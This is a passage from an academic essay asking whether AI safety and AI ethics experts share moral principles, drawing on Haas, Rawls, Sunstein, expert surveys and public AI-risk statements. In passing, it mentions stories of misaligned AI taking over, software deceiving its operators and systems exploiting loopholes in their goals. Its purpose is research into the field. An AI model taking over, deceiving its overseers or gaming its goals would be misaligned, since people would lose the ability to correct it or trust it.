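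The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in December 1948, is a well-known case of people agreeing on principles for different reasons. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain described that agreement in his 1951 book *Man and the State*. According to the Catholic Herald, he recalled that people with strongly opposed ideologies had agreed on a draft list of rights, and that they had explained, "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why." Maritain was quoting them, but the remark also expresses his own view quite well.

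Maritain believed that these people were sincerely convinced that certain things must or must not be done to people, and had not merely struck a bargain. They disagreed, in his view, only about the philosophy behind their convictions. In a passage that Elinor Gardner quotes from the same part of the book, he called these "common practical convictions" the last refuge of intellectual agreement, but enough to undertake a great work. In Rawls's terms this would be an overlapping consensus, though Maritain wrote decades earlier.

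Maritain had his own religious theory of natural rights and wanted the common project to succeed, so he was not a neutral witness. He was also not central to the drafting. *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares* (Pallares Yabur, 2018) describes his formal part in composing the Declaration as brief.

Others did ask about the reasons behind human rights while the Declaration was being written. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, surveyed thinkers in many countries on the subject. It wrote to the chair of the UN Commission on Human Rights that it would publish essays on the philosophical foundations of these rights, and mentioned contributions from Gandhi, Aldous Huxley and Maritain. According to the UNESCO magazine *Courier*, Jacques Havet, who ran the project, thought the replies reflected "nearly all ideological approaches".

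Some later writers treated the survey as proof that every culture already accepted the principles behind human rights. Most of them relied on the 30 replies that UNESCO published in 1949, in a volume introduced by Maritain. The anthropologist Mark Goodale doubts their conclusion. In *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*, he describes finding 22 more replies in the archives, along with letters from people who had refused to take part. Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote that the era of general resolutions about liberty was over. Many on the left regarded human rights as an obsolete eighteenth-century idea. The anthropologist Melville Herskovits had sent UNESCO a draft statement that questioned whether rights were universal, but the 1949 volume did not mention it.

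Goodale's findings count against the claim that everybody agreed, but they don't refute Maritain's smaller claim that some people with opposed philosophies accepted the same list. They also show how easily a researcher can overestimate agreement by reading only the contributions of those who took part. Someone who studied an expert community through a document its members had signed could make the same mistake, because the experts who refused to sign would be missing.

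### Why this might be enough for Haas

Haas's definition requires shared beliefs that give members a "value-based rationale" for what they do. Suppose a Catholic and an atheist both advise a government on its prisons, and a police chief asks them to approve beating a suspect who may know where a bomb is. Both refuse for the same value-based reason, that torture is wrong. They differ only on why it is wrong, since the Catholic says that God made each person in his image, while the atheist says that nobody's body belongs to the state. The definition requires them to share the belief that torture is wrong, but doesn't mention their reasons for believing it.

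If members also had to share a deeper justification for their beliefs, the requirement would exclude people who don't have one. Sunstein points out that hardly anybody works out a complete theory of any subject. A person can know that slavery is wrong without knowing exactly why, much as she can know that snow melts without knowing any physics. The third citizen in Rawls's model case would also have trouble meeting the requirement, since she relies on no wider doctrine. It would be odd to say that such people have no principled beliefs, when some of them will have spent their careers acting on those beliefs.

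Sunstein opens his lecture with a passage from John Stuart Mill, who made a similar observation about philosophers. Mill thought that people who differ completely in their ultimate standard often agree on "intermediate principles". If he was right, asking experts about their first principles would reveal disagreement almost everywhere, but little about whether they could work together.

Different grounds might make a community more durable. Ten prison advisers who all opposed torture because of one church's teaching could all change their minds if the church did, while a group with mixed reasons would lose only some of its members. Rawls similarly thought that the consensus would be more secure if it could include utilitarians, who judge institutions by the total or average welfare they produce.

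He doubted that they could, however, at least without revising their doctrine or making assumptions about what people want. Restricting the liberties of a few might sometimes produce more welfare overall, which would give a utilitarian a reason to abandon the principle. Some utilitarians reply that a society does better in the long run if it treats basic liberties as fixed, which gives them an indirect reason to support those liberties. Whether this is enough depends on how firmly they hold to the rule when breaking it seems to do more good.

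### Why it might not be

People with different principles can support the same wording. Article 17 of the Universal Declaration says that everyone has the right to own property "alone as well as in association with others". The owner of a private business could endorse this because of the word "alone", and a supporter of collective farms because of "in association with others". If a government then proposed to take over every private farm, they would discover that they had never shared a principle about property.

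Legislators sometimes choose vague words on purpose. Sunstein notes that they have been able to create large regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety", and leaving others to decide what this means. Such a law may be useful, but the votes for it are little evidence of what the legislators believe, since one might think a factory's emissions reasonable at a level that another would consider criminal.

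People can also agree on what a principle means but give it different weight. When the judge Stephen Breyer was asked why the US Sentencing Commission had relied on past practice instead of working out a rational scale of punishments, he answered that good arguments pointed in opposite directions. He suggested ranking all crimes by how much punishment they deserve and comparing the list with those of friends. He predicted that the lists would not match, though the friends would presumably all agree that robbery and fraud are wrong.

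Experts who share a principle may give it different weight without anyone noticing while a policy is cheap, as happened with the lead pipes. Suppose two biologists agree that a government must not let a species of fish die out to save money. One would spend up to $30 million to move a planned dam away from the fish's only river, and the other up to $300 million. Both would advise moving the dam if it costs $10 million, but only the second would if it costs $100 million.

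A more serious difficulty is that agreement may depend on factual beliefs that later turn out to be wrong. Sunstein uses endangered species as an example. Some people want to protect them because they think we have obligations to nature itself, others because the species help keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant might one day provide a medicine. All of them could campaign for the same law.

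Suppose chemists learn to design any drug they need without studying wild plants. Those who cared about medicines lose their reason to support the law. If ecologists then discover that many rare species make no difference to the stability of their ecosystems, those who cared about stability have less reason to protect those species. Only the people who believed in obligations to nature are unaffected. For the others, "we must protect endangered species" was a policy conclusion that followed from a value, such as human health, and a causal belief about what rare species do for us.

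Members of an epistemic community can hold principles that new facts could change. A doctor may believe that patients should never be deceived because she expects deception to destroy trust in medicine. She has good reason to be confident in that prediction, and a new study is unlikely to change her mind. If such beliefs didn't count as principled, anyone who judged actions by their results would have very few principles. It seems more sensible to ask how easily evidence could lead the members to disagree.

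### Four tests

These objections suggest four tests, which are not Haas's, for a group whose members agree for different reasons. The first comes from Rawls's contrast between a consensus and a truce, and the other three address the difficulties with wording, weight and changing facts.

1. Each member accepts the principle for moral reasons.
2. The principle guides members' conduct even at some cost.
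3. It rules out real policy options.
4. It survives plausible new evidence.

To test whether a party supports a rule for moral reasons, a researcher can ask, following Rawls, whether it would still support the rule if it gained power. Suppose a small laboratory and a large one both support a rule that scientists must publish the results of failed drug trials. If the small laboratory would stop supporting the rule once it became the market leader, it only wanted to restrain its competitor. The laboratory's scientists may have different reasons from their employer, so a researcher would have to ask about them separately.

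The loss in the second test can be money, a contract, a friend or an afternoon, and the larger it is, the better the evidence that the expert holds the principle. Members need to give the principle enough weight to reach the same advice given the losses that the policy would probably involve, but not exactly the same weight, which would be too much to ask of any group. The two biologists share a working principle if moving a dam usually costs $10 million, but not if it usually costs $100 million.

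The third test requires an option that a government or company is seriously considering and that every member rejects because of the principle. "No official may torture a prisoner" rules out the police chief's proposal to beat the suspect, but "Prison officers should treat inmates appropriately" rules out nothing, since he may think a beating is appropriate. Members may share a principle on one question, such as beatings, but not on another, such as long solitary confinement.

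Haas expected a community to withdraw its advice if its causal beliefs failed, so the fourth test concerns the principle rather than the advice. If members share a principle and all accept a new finding, their advice should change in the same way or stay the same for all of them. If everyone learned that the fish could live just as well in the reservoir behind the dam, both biologists would stop opposing the dam, and neither would have given up a principle. The discovery about drugs would split the supporters of the endangered species law, even though none of them disputed the discovery.

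How demanding this test is depends on which situations count as plausible. Nearly any two people would give different advice in some imaginable situation, so it would be unfair to say that a group shares no belief because its members disagree about a case that will never arise. But if many specialists already expect a finding that the members know would divide them, the members' agreement is temporary, even if they are all sincere.

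The ozone experts are a useful check on these tests, because tests that excluded one of Haas's own communities would probably be too strict. Their principle of acting before proof ruled out the policy that DuPont wanted, and Rowland and Molina defended that principle despite considerable hostility. Rowland and Tolba gave moral reasons for it, and Benedick's reasons may also have been moral. As far as anyone can tell, the ozone experts pass, although the fourth test is harder to apply because they never faced an inconvenient finding that would have shown whether they would change position together.

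The articles of the Universal Declaration fare differently on these tests. The prison advisers' ban on torture does well on all of them. The property article probably fails the third, at least for a government that has to choose between private and collective farms. A government also risked fairly little by voting for the whole list, because the Declaration was a resolution and not a binding treaty, so a vote for it is weak evidence on the second test. A delegate's response when her own government violated a right is better evidence of whether she believed in it.

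### An incompletely theorized agreement on AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed applying Sunstein's idea to experts on AI. They were concerned about a division between people working on near-term problems, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people working on long-term ones, such as catastrophic risks from much more capable systems. They described the division as "fuzzy" and thought that popular accounts exaggerated it, but warned that a split can become real if enough people believe in it.

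Stix and Maas start from the assumption that experts influence policy more when they present a united front. They cite a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in 2003, which caricatured the field and may have lost it a chance to influence policy. Biologists, by contrast, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on standards for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Stix and Maas also cite the arms controllers behind the 1972 treaty on missile defences, whose success they attribute partly to strong consensus on concrete policy goals.

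Three cases can't establish that unity produces influence. The nanotechnologists might have had little effect on policy even if they had agreed. The arms controllers are the most relevant example because Adler found that they had several factions, so they could have had the kind of agreement that Stix and Maas recommend, in which people support the same policies but have different outlooks.

Stix and Maas thought the matter was urgent because AI policy was still new. Governments had not settled how to think about the technology, and early choices might be hard to reverse. If experts competed for politicians' attention, officials might come to see them as "a series of interest groups rather than an 'epistemic community'". They claimed that cooperation would, among other benefits, present policymakers with such a community.

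Using Haas's term "epistemic community" for a group with a coherent agenda loosens his meaning, because an interest group can have such an agenda without sharing causal beliefs. Two groups of AI experts who agreed on a joint list of demands would therefore look more like an epistemic community to a minister, but the agreement would not bring them closer to meeting Haas's definition.

Under the proposal, experts can set aside an underlying disagreement and cooperate on particular policies if two conditions hold. The disagreement must be fairly intractable, either because nobody is likely to resolve it soon or because people lack the time to argue it through. There must also be an urgent practical problem that both sides recognise. Stix and Maas did not want the two groups to merge, and they expected some projects to interest only one of them.

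Some researchers have suggested several areas where experts might support the same policy for different reasons. One is the publication of AI research that people could misuse. An expert on present harms may want researchers to be careful because a new language model could help criminals or spread false information. A colleague who worries about the long term may want the same caution because she expects open publication to become dangerous as systems improve. Another area is technology that lets a government or company shape what citizens see and believe. Some experts oppose it because it exploits people now. Others fear that a future regime could use it to fix one generation's values permanently.

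Both experts in each pair have moral reasons for the policy, so these examples pass the first test. They can also pass the third if the policy is specific enough, such as a ban on a particular kind of surveillance. The fourth test is harder to pass. If researchers showed convincingly that no technology could lock in a society's values for long, the expert with the long-term concern would lose her stated reason for the ban, while her colleague would keep his. In that case, they agreed on a policy without sharing the principle behind it, and Haas would put their agreement under the policy enterprise.

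The two experts might still share a moral principle about the issue, that nobody should influence citizens' opinions by means the citizens can't see or challenge. Either expert could hold this principle whether or not values can become fixed. Sunstein's judges likewise agree on a narrow reason as well as a result, so an incompletely theorized agreement can contain the sort of belief that the middle reading requires. Whether it does depends on what the experts would say if someone asked for a reason that both could accept.

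Stix and Maas explicitly attribute a much broader common value to the two groups, an "overarching intention to contribute to responsible and ethical AI policy". Almost everyone who works on AI policy would claim this intention, including people who want no new rules, so it can't pass the third test.

Stix and Maas's proposal also covers disagreements that are not moral. They suggest that the two groups may differ over how much uncertainty is acceptable before governments act, and over what evidence can show that a risk is real. For example, researchers disagree about whether the failures of present systems are small-scale versions of problems that more advanced systems would have. Stix and Maas think experts can set such questions aside to agree on a common policy. Perhaps they can, but the questions concern causal beliefs and notions of validity, which Haas requires members of an epistemic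 community to share. A group that had to avoid these questions would not meet his definition, even if its members had identical values.

Stix and Maas call their proposal a stopgap and acknowledge three limits. Because the parties haven't examined their differences, they may not know where their agreement ends, and it could suddenly collapse when AI or its effects on society change. Experts who settle quickly on one policy may also cut short a discussion that would have led everyone to prefer another. Finally, the proposal assumes that the problems are urgent and the disagreements intractable, which some people would dispute.

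They warn most strongly that experts may agree only on wording. An agreement that developers should "ensure responsible AI development" would commit nobody to anything, and it would discourage people from discussing their real disagreements. They recommend keeping agreements close to specific policies, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

This is sensible advice for people who want to influence a government, but it makes their proposal less useful as evidence of shared values. Two experts can support the same safety test because one wants to prevent discrimination and the other wants to prevent a catastrophe, without sharing any principle beyond a wish to avoid harm. A researcher who saw only their joint proposal could not tell whether they shared a belief about AI or just a conclusion. Stix and Maas called their account of what divides the two groups an indicative sketch,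 and suggested that structured interviews or opinion surveys could improve it.

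## What interviews and surveys show about AI safety experts' values

Stix and Maas thought interviews or surveys could show more precisely what divides experts on AI. Haas's method is to first list the community's members, then examine what they have written and said.

If someone starts with a belief, such as "nobody should build a machine that might kill everyone", and then selects experts who hold it, those experts will all share the belief only because she selected them for it.

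Early publications are especially useful for studying values, because people often wrote them before they had a position to protect. An official at a government AI institute may tell legislators that she wants to protect national security, but if she wrote an essay at 22 saying she owed it to future generations to work on AI, the essay is probably better evidence of why she entered the field. She may have changed her mind since, so a researcher would also want to interview her.

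### Three ways to draw the boundary

Haas named fourteen people in the ozone community. The AI safety community is much larger and has no obvious boundary. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for AI safety papers in the output of 35 laboratories and research groups, along with some individual researchers. The groups included OpenAI, the RAND Corporation, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the UK AI Security Institute. It would be surprising if everyone at these places had the same moral outlook.

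Whether AI safety experts share values therefore depends on whom we count. There are at least three reasonable answers.

- The *effective altruist circle* consists of AI safety researchers with ties to effective altruism or to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral aims.
- *AI-risk experts* are all the technical researchers and policy specialists who work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI, whatever brought them to it.
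- The *combined field* adds AI ethics researchers.

The effective altruist circle is a subset of AI-risk experts, who are themselves a subset of the combined field. A value that unites the circle may not matter to people outside it. For example, a cryptographer who protects AI models from theft because she distrusts a hostile government is an AI-risk expert, even if she has never heard of longtermism.

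In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for the widest definition of the field. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Work on biased algorithms therefore counts as much as work on rogue AI, and they want researchers on both subjects to take part in political discussions of AI safety.

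They think many AI safety researchers would accept this definition, but that these researchers often speak and act as though the field were only about catastrophes from future systems. Philosophers call the concept people think they are using the *manifest* concept, and the one that actually guides them the *operative* concept. A questionnaire would mostly reveal the manifest concept, so to find the operative one, a researcher would have to look at what AI safety organisations fund and whom they invite to conferences.

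Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition may well improve how the field sets its priorities, as they intend. But it can't help us apply Haas's criterion, because it makes a shared aim a condition of membership. It also classifies projects rather than people. A programmer who builds a filter for hateful messages because her manager told her to is working on a safety project, but she needn't have any moral belief about it. And a general aim of reducing harm satisfies only the weak reading of the criterion.

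### The case for a single community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues make the clearest claim that some AI safety experts share values. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably permanent) have merged into one coherent "AI safety epistemic community". A talk notice from Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked, lists the four sites they studied: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

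These sites differ in how much they could reveal about values. Career advice is probably the most informative, because an adviser who tells a student which job would do the most good has to assume something about what is good. A prize shows what its sponsor thinks is worth paying for, but not why the entrants took part. A forecast may reveal almost nothing, because someone who predicts that machines will outperform people by 2035 could either welcome or dread that outcome.

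Ahmed and her colleagues begin with an imaginary student who wants to work on the ethics of technology. She joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines smarter than people, and debates AI on web forums. She decides to work on the risks of AI, takes a job at a technology company, and then finds that her community is influencing how governments think about AI. The story shows how people could come to share values by learning from the same books and friends. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* likewise describes researchers worried about existential risk as having built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities. An outsider would struggle to tell whether someone in such a setting is expressing their own convictions or repeating the community's language.

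Money might also explain why people joined. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave large sums to longtermist causes. The fund dissolved when his company went bankrupt, yet Ahmed and her colleagues report that the community kept going. This is some evidence of conviction, since people who only wanted his grants had a reason to leave, but it is weaker because other funders remained.

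Their definition of an epistemic community, "a community with clearly-defined shared values and methods of knowledge production", is looser than Haas's. The values correspond roughly to his principled beliefs and the methods to his notions of validity, but the definition omits shared causal beliefs and a policy enterprise. It also leaves unclear whether members must share a principle about AI or a whole moral outlook. The researchers mainly wanted to learn how this community develops and maintains itself, rather than test whether its members agree.

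They cite a 2022 paper by Schopmans for the definition. That paper is about expert frames, the ways experts present a problem to make some features stand out. One expert might present AI to a minister as a source of unfair decisions, and another as a threat to human survival. Frames are useful evidence of what a minister hears but weaker evidence of an expert's values, because she may choose whichever frame she expects to work. For example, an expert who cares most about extinction might talk about fraud because the minister already worries about it.

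Even within one forum, people frame AI risk differently. *From Paperclips to Bombs* analysed 884 posts on LessWrong, a web forum where many of the ideas behind AI safety developed. The posts came from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. Two framings of risk coexisted, one of which the study calls "abstract AI risk". The people using them may have had different values, or may only have expected different things to go wrong.

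In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, the law professor Frazier (2024) quotes Ahmed and her colleagues but has a different view of what holds the community together. He thinks its members share concerns about AI but may not have similar motives or backgrounds. He defines the community very loosely, including people who fear only that AI will make existing social problems worse. His article is an opinion piece and reports no interviews.

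Frazier and Ahmed could both be right, because Frazier is describing something close to the combined field and Ahmed is describing the effective altruist circle. But a person can share the circle's central fear without its philosophy. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces that fear to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people. That was decades before effective altruism, which Frazier dates to the 2010s. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also consider it an oversimplification to say that all AI safety practitioners are committed to strong longtermism, the view that the far future matters most when we decide what to do now.

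### What experts predict and what they value

Interviews should help show experts' values, because an interviewer can ask people for their reasons. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), published by the research organisation FAR AI, reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The standard questions covered what the first human-level AI would look like, when it would arrive, whether and how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, what would prevent one, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made.

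These questions are mostly about causal beliefs. None covers why a catastrophe would be wrong or what would be worth risking to avoid it. The experts disagreed about many of the causal beliefs. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be roughly a scaled-up version of the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted to some degree the story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. McLean warns that experts not included in these counts did not necessarily disagree, because not every topic came up in every interview.

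How people understood the phrase "existential catastrophe" hints at their values. Most took it to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, the philosopher Toby Ord's definition. Some talked about a takeover by machines, and others about permanent damage to society. A few emphasised extreme inequality or people gradually losing power over their own affairs.

Two experts could both tell an interviewer that they worry about an AI takeover, yet hold different values. If machines ran the world kindly and people lived well for a million years, someone who cares mainly about human welfare might see little to regret, whereas someone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves would call it a disaster. Experts' answers could also differ because their forecasts do. A person may talk about inequality because she thinks it likelier than extinction, not because she thinks it worse.

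Surveys of AI experts commonly ask for the probability of a catastrophe, but experts who give the same probability can disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a physicist and an economist both think a planned AI system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The physicist thinks nobody may impose a risk above 1 percent on the rest of the world, while the economist would accept 20 percent because the system might also cure most diseases. A lawyer puts the chance at only 2 percent but agrees with the physicist about the limit. A survey of predictions would group the physicist with the economist, even though the physicist and the lawyer share the principle and would both vote to stop the system.

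McLean's sample has other limits. Everyone in it already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. McLean chose interviewees for their seniority, how easy they were to find, and the variety of their opinions and backgrounds, but could not get an interview with anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential group that several respondents criticised. The interviews date from just after GPT-4 appeared, so some of these experts may hold different views now. They do show that people who broadly agreed that AI was dangerous could still disagree about how the danger would arise and what to do about it.

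### Measuring moral attitudes

In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, ran surveys that asked directly about morality. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend, or in keeping with human values. The surveys covered about 125 technical alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the researchers' results separately, and AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* compares the two groups.

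Respondents rated how much they agreed with statements from a version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure how much weight people give different moral concerns. AE Studio combined the answers into three scores. *Compassion* covers empathy, fairness and care for the vulnerable. *Liberty* covers personal freedom, resistance to government control and a right to private wealth. *Traditionalism* covers loyalty and respect for authority.

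| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| **Compassion** | High | Significantly higher |
| **Liberty** | Spread around the middle, with a slight lean towards liberty | Spread around the middle, with a slight lean away from it |
| **Traditionalism** | Low | Low |

The researchers' high compassion scores suggest that most of them want people to be treated well, which is roughly what the weak reading requires. Many nurses and charity workers would presumably score high too, so this probably doesn't set the researchers apart. The spread of liberty scores suggests that they don't share a political philosophy, but they might still meet the strict reading if they share some other ground that the questionnaire didn't cover.

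The questionnaire measures what Sabatier calls deep core beliefs. It provides no evidence on the middle reading, which requires a principle about AI. Two researchers with identical compassion scores could disagree about whether a company may release a system it doesn't understand.

Their general outlook does seem to affect their views on policy. AE Studio trained a program to predict researchers' opinions about AI from their personality and moral scores, and it did better than chance. The liberty score was the most useful predictor of support for a pause or dramatic slowdown in AI development, which more than 60 percent of the researchers favoured. The published account doesn't say whether researchers who valued liberty were more or less likely to support a pause. But the link makes it less safe to assume that people who agree about the danger will give the same advice whatever their politics.

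One statement in the survey came closer to a principle about AI: "alignment research that has some probability of advancing capabilities should not be done". ("Capabilities" here means how much AI systems can do.) The researchers generally disagreed with it. They may think it acceptable to make AI somewhat more powerful to make it safer. AE Studio suggests another explanation, which is that they hold a causal belief that other people are improving AI so fast that their own contribution would hardly matter. If AE Studio is right, some of these researchers might accept the principle in a world where AI advanced slowly.

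The researchers also predicted that their colleagues would see work on safety and work on capabilities as incompatible, but most did not. They were better at predicting which lines of research their colleagues found promising. In the interviews Haas recommends, an expert who says "we all believe this" may therefore be wrong about her own community, so it seems safer to ask each expert what she believes and then check the answers for agreement.

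### Longtermism among effective altruists

Longtermism had limited support among the 250 effective altruists AE Studio surveyed, although one might expect it to be popular among effective altruists in general if it held their circle together, as Ahmed's account suggests. Only about a quarter agreed to some extent that the movement's turn towards longtermism was a good thing, and about a quarter agreed to some extent that longtermist work should now be its main concern. The respondents had predicted that more than 40 percent of the community would agree.

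They also rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, although most still called AI risk somewhat promising. "Promising" is an awkward word for measuring values. A reader commenting online on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* pointed out that people may call a small cause promising because it could grow, even if they think a larger cause should come first. An effective altruist might also care deeply about extinction but doubt that another donation would prevent it.

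AE Studio offered to donate $40 for each eligible respondent to an organisation the respondent picked. Thirty-three chose a fund for charities recommended by GiveWell, which mostly help poor people stay healthy, and 32 chose a fund for animal welfare. The choice cost respondents nothing, so it doesn't show how strongly they felt, but it suggests that people who share the aim of doing the most good can disagree about whom to help.

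These results make a tie to effective altruism weak evidence of longtermism, and a researcher who inferred an AI expert's moral views from membership in the movement would often be wrong. They don't refute Ahmed and her colleagues, however, because AE Studio excluded technical alignment researchers from this sample, and the longtermists among effective altruists may be the ones who went into AI safety.

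AE Studio's samples have limits too. The company recruited almost everyone through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, which people outside effective altruism are less likely to read. Alignment researchers needed current grant funding to be eligible. Most of them were under 30, and men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. Women were slightly less likely than men to think of alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it, but the survey included only about a dozen women, so this is weak evidence of a difference in values.

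The sample included people from many organisations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18 percent of respondents said they were helping to lead an alignment organisation. AE Studio was open about favouring neglected lines of research, and it published its anonymised data so that others could check the results.

### AI safety and AI ethics

Research on AI ethics and AI safety as a combined field has mostly examined papers instead of people. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,550 papers, 1,770 on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers came from the two main conferences on the subject. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they took 383 papers from an earlier review and 1,397 from the laboratories and researchers on their list. They used software to group the papers by shared words and topics, and they themselves classified the risks and remedies.

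The research found that AI ethics researchers had long worked on injustice and harms people already suffer, while AI safety researchers mainly tried to anticipate risks from what AI systems can do. Both groups were concerned about transparency, whether other scientists could reproduce results, and weak governance.

The shared concerns are promising for cooperation, but they can rest on different values. If a company published more about how its hiring software works, it would help both a researcher looking for racial bias and one checking whether the software is deceiving its operators. Both researchers would see secrecy as a problem, but they would not agree on whom it wrongs.

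Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish three things people might mean by bridging the divide: connecting the two communities, reconciling their moral and political views, and identifying problems that both could work on. They focus on shared problems, explaining that studying the communities or their philosophical viewpoints would require anthropological or sociological research, which they call extremely important.

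Their method also makes moral reasons hard to see, because they analysed titles and abstracts, where authors seldom have room to explain why they care about a problem. They excluded blog posts for practical reasons, though AI safety researchers do much of their arguing on forums such as LessWrong. Under Haas's method, a forum post in which a researcher explains why she left physics for AI might be more useful than many abstracts.

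AI safety and AI ethics researchers seem to collaborate little. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped links between researchers across more than 6,000 papers and found that most were within a single field, while those between the two fields were fragile. It traces AI safety to philosophers who worried about existential risk, such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. An influential paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, then turned those worries into technical problems, such as how to stop a system from finding a loophole in the goal its designers gave it.

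A student who starts with that loophole problem today may never read Bostrom. She could be an excellent AI-risk expert who took up the subject because it was a good puzzle. A field's history is therefore no more reliable a guide to its present members' values than an ecology textbook was to what an official in Algiers thought about the sea.

Alignment papers often discuss the human values that an AI system should respect, but these aren't necessarily the values of the researchers who build it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examined 94 alignment papers and argues that the literature has not properly examined what human values are, or whose values AI should follow. Nearly everyone can endorse the principle that "AI should respect human values" while those questions stay open, so it would rule out few, if any, real options.

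Navaie (2026) proposes a more specific principle in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Because a catastrophe might be irreversible, Navaie argues, researchers who claim that a system is safe should have to meet an unusually high standard of proof. This resembles the ozone experts' view that governments should not wait for certainty when waiting could make the harm permanent. An engineer who agreed with Navaie about all the risks could still reject the principle, for example because she thought it would keep useful medical systems out of hospitals for years.

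Navaie says the field should adopt this principle, which isn't evidence that researchers already accept it. In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their uncertainties or limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The sample is tiny, and Navaie coded it alone. The researchers may also have believed in outside checks but lacked the money for them. Still, the papers show little sign that they were already applying the principle.

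### The missing question

The best data covers technical researchers who use LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, but it measures only their general moral attitudes. AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers did not target governance specialists, the AI-risk experts most likely to advise a minister. The studies of AI ethics researchers examine their papers, not their moral reasons. Little of this evidence covers people who work on AI safety for governments or companies and have no ties to effective altruism.

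Ahmed and her colleagues were working on a second study, about how alignment researchers do their jobs. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) invited forum readers in July 2026, in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, to answer questions that a panel of 14 alignment researchers had already answered, and promised a report comparing the two groups. They wrote that people they had talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood, which fits the mistakes AE Studio found.

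A better survey for Haas's criterion would fix the facts in advance, so that people with different forecasts answered the same question. Researchers might ask: "Suppose you knew that a new AI system had a 1 percent chance of killing a million people and would otherwise save 100,000 lives a year. Should its developer be allowed to release it?" They could then change the numbers, or replace the deaths with a million unfair refusals of credit. If AI-risk experts and AI ethics researchers would allow release in roughly the same cases, they might share a principle about which risks a developer may impose on other people. Asking them to explain their answers would help show whether they also shared the grounds that the strict reading requires.

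## What joint statements on AI risk commit their signatories to

Since 2023, AI researchers have signed about a dozen public statements on the dangers of AI. Many signatories are company executives, government advisers or AI ethics researchers. The surveys mostly missed these groups, so the statements might show whether a wider group of experts shares a principle.

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) treats earlier letters of this kind as the work of an epistemic community. He repeats Haas's requirement that members share principled beliefs. But when he applies the definition to AI researchers, he says they share causal beliefs, notions of validity and policy projects, and doesn't name any principle they share.

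### Sorting the sentences

A person who signs a statement may be endorsing a causal claim, a principle, a policy demand or some mixture. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", as with pandemics and nuclear war. The hundreds of researchers and executives who signed it assumed the causal claim that AI could wipe people out and endorsed a principle about how much this risk matters, but they demanded no policy.

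The principle is hard to reject because hardly anyone thinks extinction would be acceptable. Most people who refused to sign therefore probably doubted the causal claim or thought present harms deserved more attention. The word "priority" also doesn't specify how much to spend, so a minister could agree with the sentence and spend either a thousand dollars or a billion on AI safety.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which senior scientists from China and Western countries agree on a joint text. Five have taken place since October 2023. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the latest. The signatories predicted that within a year, groups with little technical skill would gain some of states' cyberattack abilities. They asked states to recognise a common threat and work together to prevent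 it. A government could comply purely to protect its own power stations, so the request doesn't depend on any moral principle.

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), scientists who met in Venice called for independent audits and research on how to verify safety claims. Economists use "public good" for something that benefits people whether or not they pay for it, such as a lighthouse. The term helps explain why each country might leave the work to others, which is a causal point. Silicon UK reported that the scientists who met in Beijing earlier that year compared their proposal to the cooperation that helped prevent nuclear war. But that cooperation was largely a *modus vivendi*, a truce that didn't require shared values.

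The employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July also wrote mostly about causes. They feared that once AI systems can do AI research, the technology will improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it. They also said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI progress. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for a mechanism rather than an immediate slowdown. The closest they came to a principle was that society "may need the option to buy time", which someone could endorse while hoping nobody ever uses that option.

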